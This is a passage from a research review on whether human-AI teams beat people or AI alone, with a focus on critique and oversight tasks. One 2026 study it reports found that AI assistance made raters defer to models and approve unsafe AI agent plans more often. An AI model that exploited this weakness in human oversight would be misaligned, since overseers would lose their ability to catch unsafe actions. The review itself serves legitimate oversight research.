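Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis, yet its results are similar. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, and those comparisons may not be typical.

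AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the update, and the researchers describe their audit of 30 papers at each stage as a sanity check. Individual entries may well contain errors, but agreement with the earlier analysis, which human reviewers assembled, makes it less likely that such errors produced the overall pattern. The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference, but in the update, teams gained more over people alone when the AI explained itself (p = 0.002).

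### Which help led people to over-rely

Teams do best where people are the stronger member, so one approach is to give people only those cases. Jain and colleagues gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of unassisted raters 71.3%, so the combined ratings were more accurate than the AI's alone (89.3% against 87.7%). This is synergy without any assistance, but the gain is about 30 sentences. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported results, which makes the method look slightly better than it is, though a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI.

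The nine forms of help they tested differed mainly in how much of the AI's output the raters saw, and most produced no significant gain on these sentences. Splitting the results by whether the AI's own verdict was right shows why:

- Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts together were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had right, against 71.3% for unassisted raters. On sentences the AI had wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters.
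- Raters who saw two such outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, did about as well as unassisted raters in both cases. They may have ignored the outputs.
- Raters who saw only search results and quotations from sources were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had right, again against 71.3%. On sentences the AI had wrong, they did slightly better than unassisted raters (64.0% against 61.5%), though this difference was not significant.

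Evidence without a verdict was the only form that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

This advantage did not last into a later wave of the study, when the raters had more practice. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and they did significantly worse when shown the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, than with no help. Routing without assistance was still more accurate (90.3%) than the raters or the AI alone. A critique tool that helps new reviewers may therefore need retesting on the same reviewers some months later.

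### Trials with all three arms in 2026

Two follow-up projects, which share a lead researcher with Jain and colleagues' study, tested whether the result extends beyond fact-checking. Both had unassisted, model-alone and assisted arms.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people, a model and a combination of the two on exam questions, fact look-ups, long stories and tests of whether someone is being deceptive. On 952 test items, the majority vote of people recruited online was right 49.9% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 68.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two answers reached 69.3%, a gain of about four items over the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule would have reached about 78%.

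The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, which is less than one question lower on 122 items. Almost all of the reliable improvement came on items the model answered correctly. On items it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The study had very little power to detect small effects, and its participants were not experts in the subjects.

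*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from tasks closer to real oversight, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan is safe or whether a model is lying. The study tested two kinds of help. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the second, Google's Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

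A team's accuracy equals the model's accuracy, plus the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong, minus the share that people get wrong and the model gets right. The table applies this formula to the reported figures. Each human answer is the most common choice among three raters.

| Condition (partly derived) | Model alone | People right, model wrong | People wrong, model right | People's accuracy |
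|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 65.3% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 61.7% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 63.4% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's split tasks | 63.4% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 64.5% |

People with Gemini's help did slightly better than either people or Gemini alone, which is numerically synergy. But they beat Gemini by only about one point, and they improved by agreeing with it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the corresponding fall was from 36.7% to 20.6%, and overall accuracy did not improve.

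The most worrying result for oversight is that raters judged unsafe plans less accurately with AI help. Unassisted raters correctly judged 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for raters given Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% for raters given Gemini's split tasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so the help seems to have made raters more willing to approve plans.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not prove effects of the assistance. The assistants also had no web search, while the models scored alone could search on two of the eight datasets. Still, results from the unassisted arm suggest that combining people and models could help. They made different mistakes often enough that choosing whichever was right each time would have given 78.0% accuracy with Sonnet. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's than the two models'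 errors did with each other. But across 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence signal, the researchers' rules for choosing between person and model scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two, even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

### How far these results apply to critiques

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as reviewers who use critiques do. Many critic models are also now stronger than the contractors they assist. In both meta-analyses, when the AI was stronger than the human, teams tended to beat the human alone but lose to the AI alone. Jain and colleagues interpret the CriticGPT result as a case where the critic beat individual people but the team did not beat the critic.

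Teams might do better than average at critique, partly because listing flaws is an open-ended task, and a person and a model can combine their lists. Kim and colleagues found that 81.8% of the criticisms that only AI reviewers had raised were correct. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that human referees had criticised, but matched only 46.3% of their specific criticisms. A referee who added the AI's points to their own would therefore produce a mostly correct review that is fuller than either could write alone. Synergy in recall should be easy to achieve as long as reviewers keep looking for flaws themselves.

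Verdicts can't be combined the way lists of flaws can. If the reviewer thinks an answer is sound and the critic thinks it is flawed, the team has to choose one judgment. Synergy in listing flaws may therefore never improve the ratings used in RLHF training. The meta-analysis's positive estimate for creation tasks is also weak evidence for synergy on lists, because it was not significantly different from zero.

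The other reason is that checking a flaw may be easier than finding one. If teams lose because weaker people cannot tell when to trust a stronger model, a critique should help by narrowing that judgement to a single claim. Most of the experiments in this section gave people a recommended answer to accept or reject, which is much harder to check. People did better than the averages suggest when they had something to look up, as with the quotations in Bowman and colleagues' stories and Jain and colleagues' sources.

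The argument works only for critiques that include their own evidence. A critique that asserts a flaw without evidence is more like the verdicts and reasoning that misled Jain and colleagues' raters. When the critic misses the flaw, the reviewer is in the same position as Recchia and colleagues' participants, who searched, found no contradiction and became more confident.
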